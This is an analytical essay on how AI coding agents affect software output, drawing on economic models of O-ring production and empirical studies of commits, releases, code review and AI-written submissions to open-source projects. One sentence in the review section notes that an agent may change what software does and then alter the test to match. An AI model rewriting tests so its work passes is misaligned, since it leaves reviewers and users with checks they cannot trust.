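Adding more coding agents costs little, so how much they can contribute depends heavily on whether the work is foolproof or O-ring. Ten agents of middling quality are worth a lot in foolproof work and may be worth nothing in O-ring work. Prototypes are close to foolproof, because a bad one does no harm to the other nineteen that Ng's students build. So are websites for separate clients and the sales charts that a developer makes for colleagues. A payment system is much closer to O-ring production, as is a change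 to a database that every other part of the shop relies on. Even the repeat-order button, which looks like a small job, involves stock, prices and payment, and an error in any of them spoils it. A prototype can also become O-ring work, with no change to its code, once customers start paying through it.

Most work probably lies between the extremes. Jones calls his model a stark case and cites evidence from Hendricks that the elasticity of substitution between workers of different skill may be about 5, which would make them good but imperfect substitutes.

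Even in foolproof work, output grows more slowly than the number of workers. Jones adds up everyone's skill and raises the total to a power below 1, because other inputs, such as land, are limited. If the power is two thirds, ten times as much labour produces 4.6 times as much output. For example, the number of gardens in a town limits how much work gardeners can do, and extra sales charts are of no use once the shop's managers have no time to look at them.

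Companies can also make O-ring work less vulnerable to one worker's failure by adding a backup, an exception Kremer mentions. Suppose a second pilot can take over if the first one fails. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the other, both fail only one time in a hundred, so two mediocre pilots do equal one excellent one. Similarly, three coding agents that each solve a problem half the time will produce at least one correct solution seven times in eight, provided they fail independently, but someone still has to recognise the correct one. Three copies of one model that fail on the same problems are no better than a single copy.

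Mistakes along a chain of tasks spoil fewer products when they fall on the same ones. If ten tasks each go wrong 5 per cent of the time, 95 per cent of products are sound when the mistakes always coincide, compared with about 60 per cent when they are independent. A company that uses one AI model for everything may therefore have fewer spoilt products than Kremer's formula predicts, but it may also get less protection from having the model check its own work.

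### What happens to the time that AI saves

Kremer's model assigns each task to a different worker. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead considers one worker who divides a fixed amount of time among all the tasks in a job. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which the paper calls the "focus" mechanism.

The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. The quality of a task done by hand is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the worker's productivity, and the qualities of all n tasks multiply. With h hours in total, the worker does best to spend h/n on each. The company can rent a machine for any task at a cost r, and the machine does that task with a fixed quality θ. If machines take over k of the tasks,

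output before = (ah/n)ⁿ

output after = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a developer's job consists of specifying, coding, testing and documenting. The quality of each task equals the share of time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. A developer who spends a quarter of the time on each task achieves a quality of 0.25 on each and an output of 0.25⁴, or 0.0039. If a machine takes over the documentation with a quality of only 0.11, the developer can spend a third of the time on each of the other three tasks, and output rises to 0.11 × (1/3)³, or 0.0041. That is 4 per cent more, even though the machine is less than half as good at documentation as the developer was.

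Under the model's formula for output, the machine breaks even at a quality of 27/256, or about 0.105, so 0.11 is just enough. But the formula leaves out the machine's rent. At 0.11 the machine raises output by 4 per cent, so it is worth using only if the rent is less than the value of that extra output.

How good a machine must be to avoid lowering output depends on the number of tasks in the job. With two tasks, it must be at least half as good as the worker, and with four, at least 42 per cent as good. A single machine that is less than 37 per cent as good as the worker lowers output however many tasks there are.

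A poor machine raises output only when the worker is badly overstretched. In the example, every task improves by a third when it gets a third more time. But a developer who already does all four tasks right 95 per cent of the time has little room to improve. Even if the extra time made three of the tasks perfect, the machine would have to do the fourth right more than 81 per cent of the time to raise output.

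Extra time may not raise quality. Benzell objected on the podcast that if basketball stopped rewarding height, tall players couldn't turn their height into agility, and added that people may take the time as leisure. Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, grants that workers can spend the time they save on what they enjoy. For example, a software engineer who saves time on documentation and debugging might use it to refine a favourite tool. That refinement may be worth as little to the company as METR's "Cadillac tasks".

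### Why one machine may fail where three succeed

Automating one task changes what the company gains from automating the next. This can lead a company to adopt several machines at once or none at all, as the four-task example shows when the machines are better. In the table, the developer's unaided output is 1, and each machine has a quality of 0.5 and rents for 8, in the same units as output.

| Tasks automated | Quality of each task still done by hand | Output | Output minus rent |
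|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.33 | 4.7 | −3.3 |
| Two | 0.5 | 16 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| All four | – | 16 | −16 |

One machine loses money and two do worse than none, but three are clearly worth having, because each additional machine multiplies a larger output for the same rent. But a fourth machine halves output, because it replaces a developer who can now give all their time to a single task.

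Companies may adopt machines suddenly even when the machines improve gradually. At this rent, a company should use no machines if their quality is 0.46, and three if it is 0.47. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, companies also adopt AI for several steps together, but they do so because neighbouring steps are easier to hand over as a group.

A company that tries one AI tool and sees no benefit may therefore be wrong to conclude that the tool doesn't work. But that conclusion could equally be right, and the company can't use the O-ring model to tell which is true without trying more tools.

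An output of 32 is consistent with the ceiling on quality gains because the developer starts at 0.0039, or 1/256 of perfect quality, so output could rise as much as 256-fold. A developer who starts at 95 per cent on all four tasks can gain at most 23 per cent. The example measures the quality of one product, and a company whose product is 32 times as good doesn't necessarily have more products to sell.

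### Who gets paid more

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. In the table, a developer without machines who does one task 10 per cent better adds 0.1 to output. With three machines, doing the last task 10 per cent better adds 3.2, so employers who compete for good developers should be willing to pay more for them. Gans and Goldfarb therefore think that the usual forecasts, which count the tasks in a job that AI can do, overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

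Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* takes the paper as a sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. The paper's result is weaker, because pay can rise while labour's share falls. If output doubles and total pay rises by half, labour's share shrinks by a quarter.

Pay per worker can also rise while the number of workers falls. In Imas's example, ten people who each make one calculator a day become able to make ten each. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the company needs one worker and dismisses the other nine. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, it hires more. Similarly, a software company that can build ten times as many features needs customers who want them.

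Workers' position may also change abruptly once only one task is left to automate. Imas argues that a company has the most to gain from automating that last task, because only then can it save the whole wage. One reader of the essay concluded that people in such jobs will become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value. Gans is less certain about the period before that, since a worker may be contributing more than ever just as the company gets a credible alternative to them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) sets a much stricter condition than Gans and Goldfarb, and expects automation to benefit workers only if AI vastly outperforms them.

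Workers won't all benefit equally, because they aren't all equally good at the tasks that remain. Benzell and Myers extend Kremer's model to workers who each do two tasks and whose output is the square root of the product of their two skills. For example, a developer with a skill of 9 in coding and 4 in writing specifications produces 6, while a developer with 1 in coding and 9 in specifications produces 3. An AI tool with a coding skill of 4 helps only the second developer, who now also produces 6. A tool with a coding skill of 16 replaces both developers' coding and puts the second ahead, with the first producing 8 and the second 12.

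In many of the cases Benzell and Myers study, inequality falls and then rises like this as the technology improves. Freund and Mann (2026) likewise find in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that the effect on pay depends on a worker's whole set of skills. They estimate that moderate exposure to AI benefits workers on average.

### When a company can take the job apart

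The focus mechanism assumes that the same person keeps every task the machine doesn't do. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask when that is true. In a "weak bundle", the company can easily separate the tasks, so AI does some of them and the job becomes narrower. If customers then don't buy much more of the product, workers lose out. In a "strong bundle", separating the tasks costs too much, so one person still does them all, with help from AI.

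According to a summary of Garicano's talk at Princeton, a bundle of tasks may be strong because the tasks have to be coordinated, because knowledge from one helps with another, or because nobody can measure their results separately. The summary's example is radiologists, who talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases as well as reading scans. They remain among the best-paid doctors despite a well-known warning in 2016 that AI would displace them. A developer who has to understand the code to judge whether a specification is feasible has a strong bundle for the second reason. Someone who turns finished designs into web pages probably has a weak one.

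Companies can also combine tasks in new ways. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that AI may change the boundaries between jobs without automating anything, by making it easier to pass on the context for a piece of work. A strong bundle of tasks may also protect a senior job while the junior job that used to supply the automated task disappears. It is unclear how often any of this happens because direct evidence from real projects remains limited, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026).

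Colleagues' motivation may suffer as well. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, model a team whose tasks depend on one another and whose members each see whether the person before them made an effort. In an all-human team, anyone who slacks off can expect those after them to do the same, so the project will probably fail and nobody will get a bonus. This threat keeps everyone working. An AI agent always does its part, so slacking doesn't spread past it, and the company has to pay the remaining people more to keep up their effort.

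Cheng and colleagues find that, in a team of three, the company should never replace the middle worker, who passes the threat along, and may do best to leave some of its AI unused. They also find that the company should automate either all of a worker's tasks or none, whereas in Gans and Goldfarb's model workers benefit because machines take over only some of their tasks. The results differ partly because Gans and Goldfarb don't consider whether people make an effort, while Cheng and colleagues assume that AI costs as much as a person and works equally well.

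The O-ring theory also applies less as companies find other ways to get the same result. Benzell notes that there are now several ways to reach space, each with different weak points, so a fault in one no longer stops everyone. He and Fradkin think the theory describes individual workers much better than whole economies, although Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a related weak-link argument to economic growth.

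Fradkin also pointed out that when people hand over a task, they lose what they would have learned by doing it. Editing a podcast transcript is hard for someone who wasn't part of the conversation, because they don't know what the speakers were trying to say. A developer who leaves all the coding to an agent may have the same problem when reviewing the code. The extra hours for review would then improve the review less than the focus mechanism predicts, and might not make up for what the developer no longer knows about the code.

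## How much of the extra code becomes software that people use?

Two large studies suggest that only a small part of the extra code becomes software that people use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who use every kind of AI coding tool change about 17 times as many lines of code as before, but publish only about 30 per cent more releases. Chen and Stratton find that companies with coding agents write 30 per cent more lines but don't clearly complete more work. App stores are receiving many more new apps, but people use new apps no more than before. Both studies attribute the gap to the human work that follows coding, but other explanations fit much of the evidence.

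### Three generations of tools

In a paper from May 2026, Demirer and colleagues combined public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal data on who uses Copilot. They followed more than 100,000 developers and compared three generations of tools: autocomplete (code completion), interactive agents and autonomous agents. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a whole task alone, then submit a pull request.

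People often try a new tool when they are busy with a project, so their output may rise for reasons unrelated to the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools but had been similarly active one year earlier. Someone who first used Claude Code on 10 June 2025 would be paired with someone who submitted a pull request on 10 June 2024 and had made about as many commits in the weeks before. They used the earlier year because developers in the comparison group might have been using AI privately in 2025, which would have hidden part of the effect.

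The researchers divided each developer's weekly output by that person's own average before adoption, then compared the change with the partner's. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting. In the first week with an interactive agent, commits rose by 259 per cent, more than twice the increase in the later period.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
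|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

The last column is the sum of the other three. For commits, 36, 109 and 34 per cent add up to about 180 per cent more, or 2.8 times as many. This assumes that the gains can be added together, although the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. Autonomous agents have no figure for releases because they can't publish releases themselves.

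For interactive agents alone, the pass-through from lines of code to releases is less than 3 per cent (20 divided by 741). From pull requests to releases, it is about 31 per cent. A developer who can do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day", as Demirer told MIT Sloan, may still release software only slightly more often.

### Whose output rose?

The 20 per cent rise in releases is an average, and the results varied widely by tool. Releases rose by 29 per cent among people who adopted Claude Code, by about 1 per cent among those who adopted Copilot's interactive agent, and hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex. Differences between the users may explain some of this gap. Claude Code runs mainly from the command line, so Demirer and colleagues suspect that it attracts more sophisticated programmers.

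The averages also give a hobbyist the same weight as a full-time programmer. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 per cent, although together they make only 11 per cent more commits. Before adoption, the typical user of an interactive agent made two or three public commits a week. With the agent, the least active quarter of developers made 217 per cent more commits and the most active quarter made 62 per cent more. The most active tenth made 12 per cent more, and the tenth who had published the most releases published no more of them than before.

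The results for releases cover a smaller group than the other results, because a percentage rise from zero can't be calculated. Only about one in six Claude Code adopters had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. The figures therefore leave out people who had published nothing recently but started to because of AI. The drop from commits to releases may also be partly because the two rows describe different people.

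### The same test on tools without AI

To find out how much of the gain comes from a burst of enthusiasm, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. Commits jumped after people adopted either tool, but most of the jump soon faded. GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect, while Docker's adopters still made 23 per cent more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Even if none of that 23 per cent were a real effect of Docker, and the estimate for interactive agents were similarly inflated, the agents would still raise commits by 86 per cent.

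Much less of the gain in releases remains after the same subtraction. Docker's adopters published 12 per cent more releases, so only 8 of the agents' 20 percentage points would remain, too few to distinguish from zero. This calculation is pessimistic, since Docker probably does help people release software.

Other checks suggest that the effect on coding is real. Adopters and their partners followed similar trends before adoption, and the 36 per cent rise in commits with autocomplete is not far from the 26 per cent that Cui and colleagues found in field experiments. The effect of Claude Code on its earliest adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The effect on early users of autocomplete, whose tool stayed the same in the months studied, showed no such rise.

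The study covers only public projects. According to Microsoft's internal records, about three quarters of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent in November 2025 did so entirely in private projects. Microsoft also has an interest in the result, and Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for the company.

### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, which they quantify with their model of layers. They chose the values that best reproduce the autocomplete results. Results from agents would have been harder to use, because agents help with later stages as well as with writing code.

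The model has two unknowns. The weight of earlier output determines how quickly gains shrink overall, and the elasticity of substitution determines where they shrink most. With a low elasticity, most of the loss comes at the first step. This is the pattern for autocomplete, where a 228 per cent rise in lines of code becomes a 51 per cent rise in files. The best fit is a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of about 0.25.

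| Stage | Model's prediction | Actual rise with autocomplete | Actual rise with Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% | 68% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% | 4% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 12% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. The gains from interactive agents exceed the model's predictions at every stage, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign that agents also help directly with the later stages.

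The estimate depends heavily on files rising less than lines of code, and no reviewer is involved between those two stages. A tool that writes wordier code would produce the same gap. Demirer and colleagues reply that with autocomplete, developers accept or reject each suggestion themselves. But if the calculation starts from the rise in files instead, an elasticity of 1, which implies no ceiling, fits the remaining autocomplete figures about as well as 0.25.

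Docker's results raise a further doubt, because its adopters changed 183 per cent more lines and the gains then shrank roughly as the model predicts for autocomplete. Human effort may limit the benefit of any tool that increases coding, or people who start something new may change many lines at first, whether or not anyone holds them up later. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and its result suggestive, so 0.25 is better understood as a sign of strong complements than as a measured constant.

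### More apps, but no more use

A release may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also examined four places where people get software. Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store (which offers browser extensions) all received more new items after interactive agents appeared in February 2025, but SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not.

| Store | New items per month, earlier | New items per month, 2026 | Use of new items in their first three months | Share of new items with hardly any users |
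|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April) | Roughly stable | From 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Roughly stable | Slightly higher |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling, as before 2025 | From 18% to 31% |

The researchers measured use by downloads, except in the App Store, where they counted ratings because Apple doesn't publish download numbers. Software had "hardly any users" if, within three months, it got fewer than 10 ratings in the App Store, 100 downloads on Google Play or 10 downloads in the Chrome Web Store.

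The timing suggests that AI contributed to the growth, but without a comparison group this can't be proved. Chrome extensions were already increasing faster in 2024, before interactive agents arrived. On Google Play, the change was mainly the end of a long decline from over 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020.

Users may have benefited from new apps even though total use stayed flat. Someone who replaces a mediocre recipe app with one that suits them better is better off without using more apps. Demirer and colleagues reject this explanation because a growing share of new apps reaches almost nobody. But the number of new apps that find users can rise even as their share falls. If new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month and the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. The evidence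 against a wave of popular new apps is stronger, because such a wave would have raised total use.

### What happened inside companies

App stores and public projects leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use or for business customers. Chen and Stratton studied this work using data from Jellyfish, whose software helps firms monitor their engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and compares early with late adopters of AI.

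AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had little effect. Lines of code rose by 12 per cent, commits by 9 per cent and pull requests by 5 per cent, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Coding agents had a larger and clearer effect, raising lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent.

Chen and Stratton used Jira, a program teams use to track their tasks, to measure what the firms delivered. A task in Jira is called an issue and counts as resolved once the work is in use. A project or feature made up of many issues is called an epic. For the online shop, the repeat-order button would be an epic, and making it handle sold-out items might be one of its issues. Resolved issues and completed epics both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

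The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12 per cent, but a smaller rise is possible. If output rose by 10 per cent, a third of the gain in lines of code and more than two fifths of the gain in pull requests would have reached the finished product.

Firms might also have put more work into each issue, in which case the count would have missed some of the growth. Chen and Stratton checked this with a machine learning model that predicts how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change after firms adopted AI.

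After firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of pull requests needed revision. One junior engineer told the researchers that "code review was still the bottleneck". Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, reports that only one senior engineer could approve the junior engineer's work, and looked at it about once a week.

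Jellyfish advertises a much larger gain in *From Hype to Impact*, where a trend line across companies suggests that going from no AI use to full use doubles the pull requests merged per engineer. But the line partly compares different companies, and those that use the most AI may have been faster all along. Chen and Stratton look at how each firm's output changed when it adopted AI, and find a rise of 23 per cent.

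### Fewer new hires, but no fewer staff

Chen and Stratton find no clear sign that firms used agents to cut staff instead of delivering more software. They counted each firm's employees from LinkedIn profiles and can rule out that agents reduced total employment by more than 2.9 per cent. Their estimate for engineers is less precise, so they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent.

A slowdown in hiring could easily go unnoticed within these margins. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub when it launched Copilot for large companies in January 2023. These firms reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed, and buying Copilot was easier during a review. The review date therefore affected when a firm adopted Copilot but was unrelated to how fast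 the firm was growing.

Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review were hiring 29 per cent fewer technical staff a year later, about 39 people a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Employees did not leave or lose their jobs more often. At the study's average firm, which has 8,000 people, 16 fewer hires a quarter come to 0.8 per cent of the staff over a year, far too few for Chen and Stratton to detect. The data end in June 2025, so the result mostly concerns autocomplete and chat rather than agents.

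Raymond and Dillon also found that firms that adopted Copilot early were already hiring more people before its launch. This casts some doubt on Chen and Stratton's assumption of parallel trends. If early adopters were already growing faster, the true effect of AI on output may be even smaller than the estimate.

### Why individual developers gained more than companies

In both main studies, the gains shrink between writing the code and people using the software, but the size of the initial gains differs greatly.

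| | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts the tool | An individual developer | A firm |
| Where the code is | Public projects | Company projects |
| Commits | +109% (interactive agents) | +20% (agents) |
| Pull requests | +65% | +23% |
| Measure of final output | Releases | Resolved issues, completed epics |
| Change in final output | +20% | Not significant, at most +12% |

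Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies define adoption. In a related analysis, Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter from the day it starts using a business licence, even if some of its engineers never open the tool. If agents raise commits by 60 per cent for a third of the engineers and do nothing for the others, the firm's commits rise by 20 per cent. Demirer and colleagues measure only people who chose to use the tool, who may be the ones who benefit most.

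The kind of developer matters as well. Professional engineers probably have more in common with the most active people on GitHub than with the average user, and the most active tenth made only 12 per cent more commits with interactive agents, compared with an overall average of 109 per cent. The 12 per cent figure is much closer to Chen and Stratton's 20 per cent. Companies also tend to require a colleague to approve new code, whereas someone with their own project can publish whatever they like.

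The measures of output aren't equivalent. A developer may publish a release after fixing one typo or after a year's work, and a Jira issue covers however much work a manager chose to record as one task. Counts of releases and Jira issues measure how much is delivered rather than its value, and only app store data gives some indication of whether anyone uses the software.

### Is human effort really what holds the code back?

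Chen and Stratton find that reviews take longer, which is consistent with a shortage of reviewers. But Pipeline Mag reports that reviewers also requested nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests were no larger. This suggests that reviewers were slowed down by worse drafts as well as more of them. Pipeline Mag concludes that hiring more reviewers may be the wrong remedy. It adds that companies may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would slow reviews of good code too.

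The extra code may also be of little value. Developers may be adding experiments and "Cadillac tasks" that no customer would miss, in which case faster reviews wouldn't help much. Wordy code can explain a rise in lines, but not why releases grow so much less than pull requests. The extra code doesn't seem to be especially faulty either. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that when one company told its developers to double their output, the number of changes they later had to undo or fix stayed flat. Some of the work may be useful without counting as output. Jellyfish suggests that engineers spend the time they save on writing more tests and tidying up old code, and that cautious companies use AI mainly for minor bugs and maintenance.

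A company could test whether it is short of reviewers or of worthwhile code by giving extra reviewers to half of its teams, chosen at random. If those teams merge more code but don't complete more work that customers use, the company was short of worthwhile code.

Companies might also be delivering more in each release. If the online shop still publishes a new version every second Friday, but each version now contains ten improvements instead of five, its output has doubled with the same number of releases. Demirer and colleagues can't rule this out, because they counted releases without measuring what was in them. Chen and Stratton's results are harder to explain this way, because they counted issues rather than releases and found no increase in the predicted time per issue. For public projects, researchers could compare the lists of changes that developers publish with each release.

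It may be too early to see the full effect. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases rise gradually after a developer adopts an agent, as expected if code takes months to reach users. Their main results stop at 30 weeks, and they follow each new app for only three months. If delay explains the gap, completed work should eventually catch up with coding, but if review is the bottleneck, the backlog of pull requests should keep growing until developers submit fewer.

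Alternatively, users may not want much more software. People have only so much time for new apps, and search results can show only a few of them, so a good app may fail because nobody finds it. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish this explanation from a decline in quality. Independent testers could do so by rating random samples of new apps from 2024 and 2026 without knowing each app's year. Similarly, a company may have only a few requests worth building. Jira records waiting requests, so researchers could check whether firms with a long backlog gain more from agents than firms with a short one.

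Both studies describe tools that are out of date. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study adopted agents in 2025, and the data in the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper end in March 2026. Better models could narrow the gap if their code needs less checking or if they take over some of the later stages, as Demirer and colleagues expect. If they mainly write more code, the gap will widen.

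The step from autocomplete to interactive agents doubled the gain in releases from 10 to 20 per cent, but increased the gain in pull requests about sixfold. As a share of the gain in pull requests, the gain in releases therefore fell from about 93 to 31 per cent, though the first figure is very uncertain because both of autocomplete's gains were small.

Chen and Stratton updated their paper on 14 November 2026 with data from 655 firms up to August. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) argues that the update supports his view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it. If he is right, code review was still a bottleneck after several months of newer models.

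## Who handles the extra output?

People who check, run or read what others produce handle most of the extra output. When one software company doubled its pull requests per developer, each reviewer had about twice as many to review, and a growing share of the code was approved without comment or received no human review. Volunteers who maintain open-source software or screen research papers face a similar surge in submissions from strangers, and some now turn them away.

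### What each person has to do

Suppose a developer at the online shop has a coding agent write the repeat-order button in an hour instead of a day. The reviewer receives code that looks finished. Reviewers used to check an author's reasoning, but an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the code exists, as Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* (2026). One developer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The shop's reviewer has to work out what the code is for before judging whether it is right.

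Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this extra work "reviewability debt", meaning the explanation, testing and responsibility that the author left out and the reviewer must supply. The 239 practitioners they surveyed were willing to review an AI-written pull request if it was limited in scope, came with reasons and evidence of testing, and had a person behind it who would answer questions and maintain the code.

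Senior engineers review the changes nobody else can judge, such as a new way of taking payments. Testers have to check the tests as well as the code, because an agent may change what the software does and then alter the test to match. Operations staff, who keep the software running, have to repair it when it fails, even at night and even if no colleague can explain how it works. Managers have to decide which of the many finished changes to release to customers, and which can be released without a person reading them.

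Many people both produce the extra output and handle it. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, frequent AI users also reported having more code to review and constantly having to check what AI had written. Some felt that others expected more of them simply because they had the tools.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and colleagues studied what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on AI spending and had plenty of new code, so its results are closer to a best case than to an average.

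The email had little immediate effect, but the company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

To find out how much of this was due to AI, the researchers used the same staggered design as Chen and Stratton, but compared developers rather than firms. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept growing with use, reaching about 1.5 times the old level by April 2026. The comparison leaves out anything that raised everyone's output in the same month, including better AI models released to everyone at once. AI's full effect at the company could therefore be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

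Even the figure of 1.5 is uncertain. Two other statistical methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, gave average effects of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but productive people may simply use AI more. Output rose by 44 per cent in newer parts of the code and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the second figure is uncertain. This fits the conjecture that AI helps less with old code, but the newer parts also used more modern technology.

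The gain was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

A public target may also lead people to raise the number without achieving what it was supposed to measure, a risk known as Goodhart's law. Developers don't seem to have gamed the count this way. The easiest method would have been to split the same work into more pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased more than pull requests in general. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, nobody measured what the extra code was worth to customers.

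### What reviewers did with twice the work

The company also had more developers than before, so its total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, which left each reviewer with about twice the load. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026, and the study's percentages imply roughly this breakdown:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Share in April 2026 |
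|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or other review with written comments | 39 | 65 | 21% |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 | 47% |
| None | 11 | 99 | 32% |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 100% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. People either approved most of the additional code without comment or did not review it. The share of pull requests checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, and within months of the email it overtook the share that people reviewed.

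A reviewer who approves work without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all, and the company can't tell which from its records. Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model at least suggests why overloaded reviewers would check less.

Pull requests that got written comments took longer. Before the target, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from the first commit to the end of review. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across the whole company came back down mainly because more code was merged without written comments.

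### Weaker review, or less wasted review?

The most obvious signs of bad code did not increase. The share of pull requests that cancelled an earlier change fell slightly. Developers fixed bugs a little more often after merging AI-written code, but they also added features more often, so they were probably busier.

One explanation is that much of the human review had been unnecessary. Reviewers were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment before the company set its target. If those reviews rarely caught anything, skipping some of them saved time without lowering quality. The automated reviewers may also have found the routine faults that people used to look for.

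Another possibility is that review became weaker but the damage had not yet appeared. Cancelled changes and quick fixes reveal only the faults that someone notices soon. They miss security holes and code that will be hard to change in two years, and the researchers had no data on outages. Colleagues also learn how the software works by reading one another's code, and a company may not notice the loss of that knowledge until something breaks. Even if the fault rate stays at, say, one change in fifty, three times as many changes mean three times as many failures.

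Data from Faros AI, which monitors engineering teams, suggest that code review has weakened. According to Osmani, Faros followed 22,000 developers and found that incidents per pull request more than tripled as teams went from light to heavy use of AI, while 31 per cent more pull requests were merged with no review. Osmani warns that Faros sells to companies with this problem. The figures also don't show that the missing reviews caused the incidents, since the code may have been worse.

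The results from He and colleagues make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But they can't show that human review was unnecessary, because automated reviewers took over part of the reviewing during the same period. If quality held up, it may be because the automated reviewers did that work adequately.

The company's count of merged pull requests could not have revealed a problem with code review. A merged pull request counts as one whether a colleague studied it for an hour or approved it unread, and writing careful comments adds nothing to the reviewer's own total. The researchers advise companies to set targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output.

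### Maintainers and code from strangers

In open-source projects, authors and reviewers usually don't share an employer. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which pull requests and bug reports to accept.

For six years, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people to report security flaws. They stopped in January 2026, after AI-written reports had overwhelmed them, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, so the maintainers had to read three to five times as many reports to find one real flaw. Senders had little to lose by submitting a wrong report, and they could still earn a reward if it turned out to be valid.

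Afroz and colleagues also looked for signs of the problem in more than two million pull requests and reported issues from 294 widely used projects. Submissions rose in 2025, and maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. Among people who contributed only once, the accepted share was 18 per cent lower than expected from earlier trends. AI is a plausible cause, but the method can't separate its effect from that of any other changes that year, such as maintainers becoming stricter.

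In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", a common word for low-quality AI output, and found 1,786. Of these, 13 were submitted in September 2025, 342 in May 2026 and 335 in July, the last month in the study. Maintainers accepted only 11 of the 1,786.

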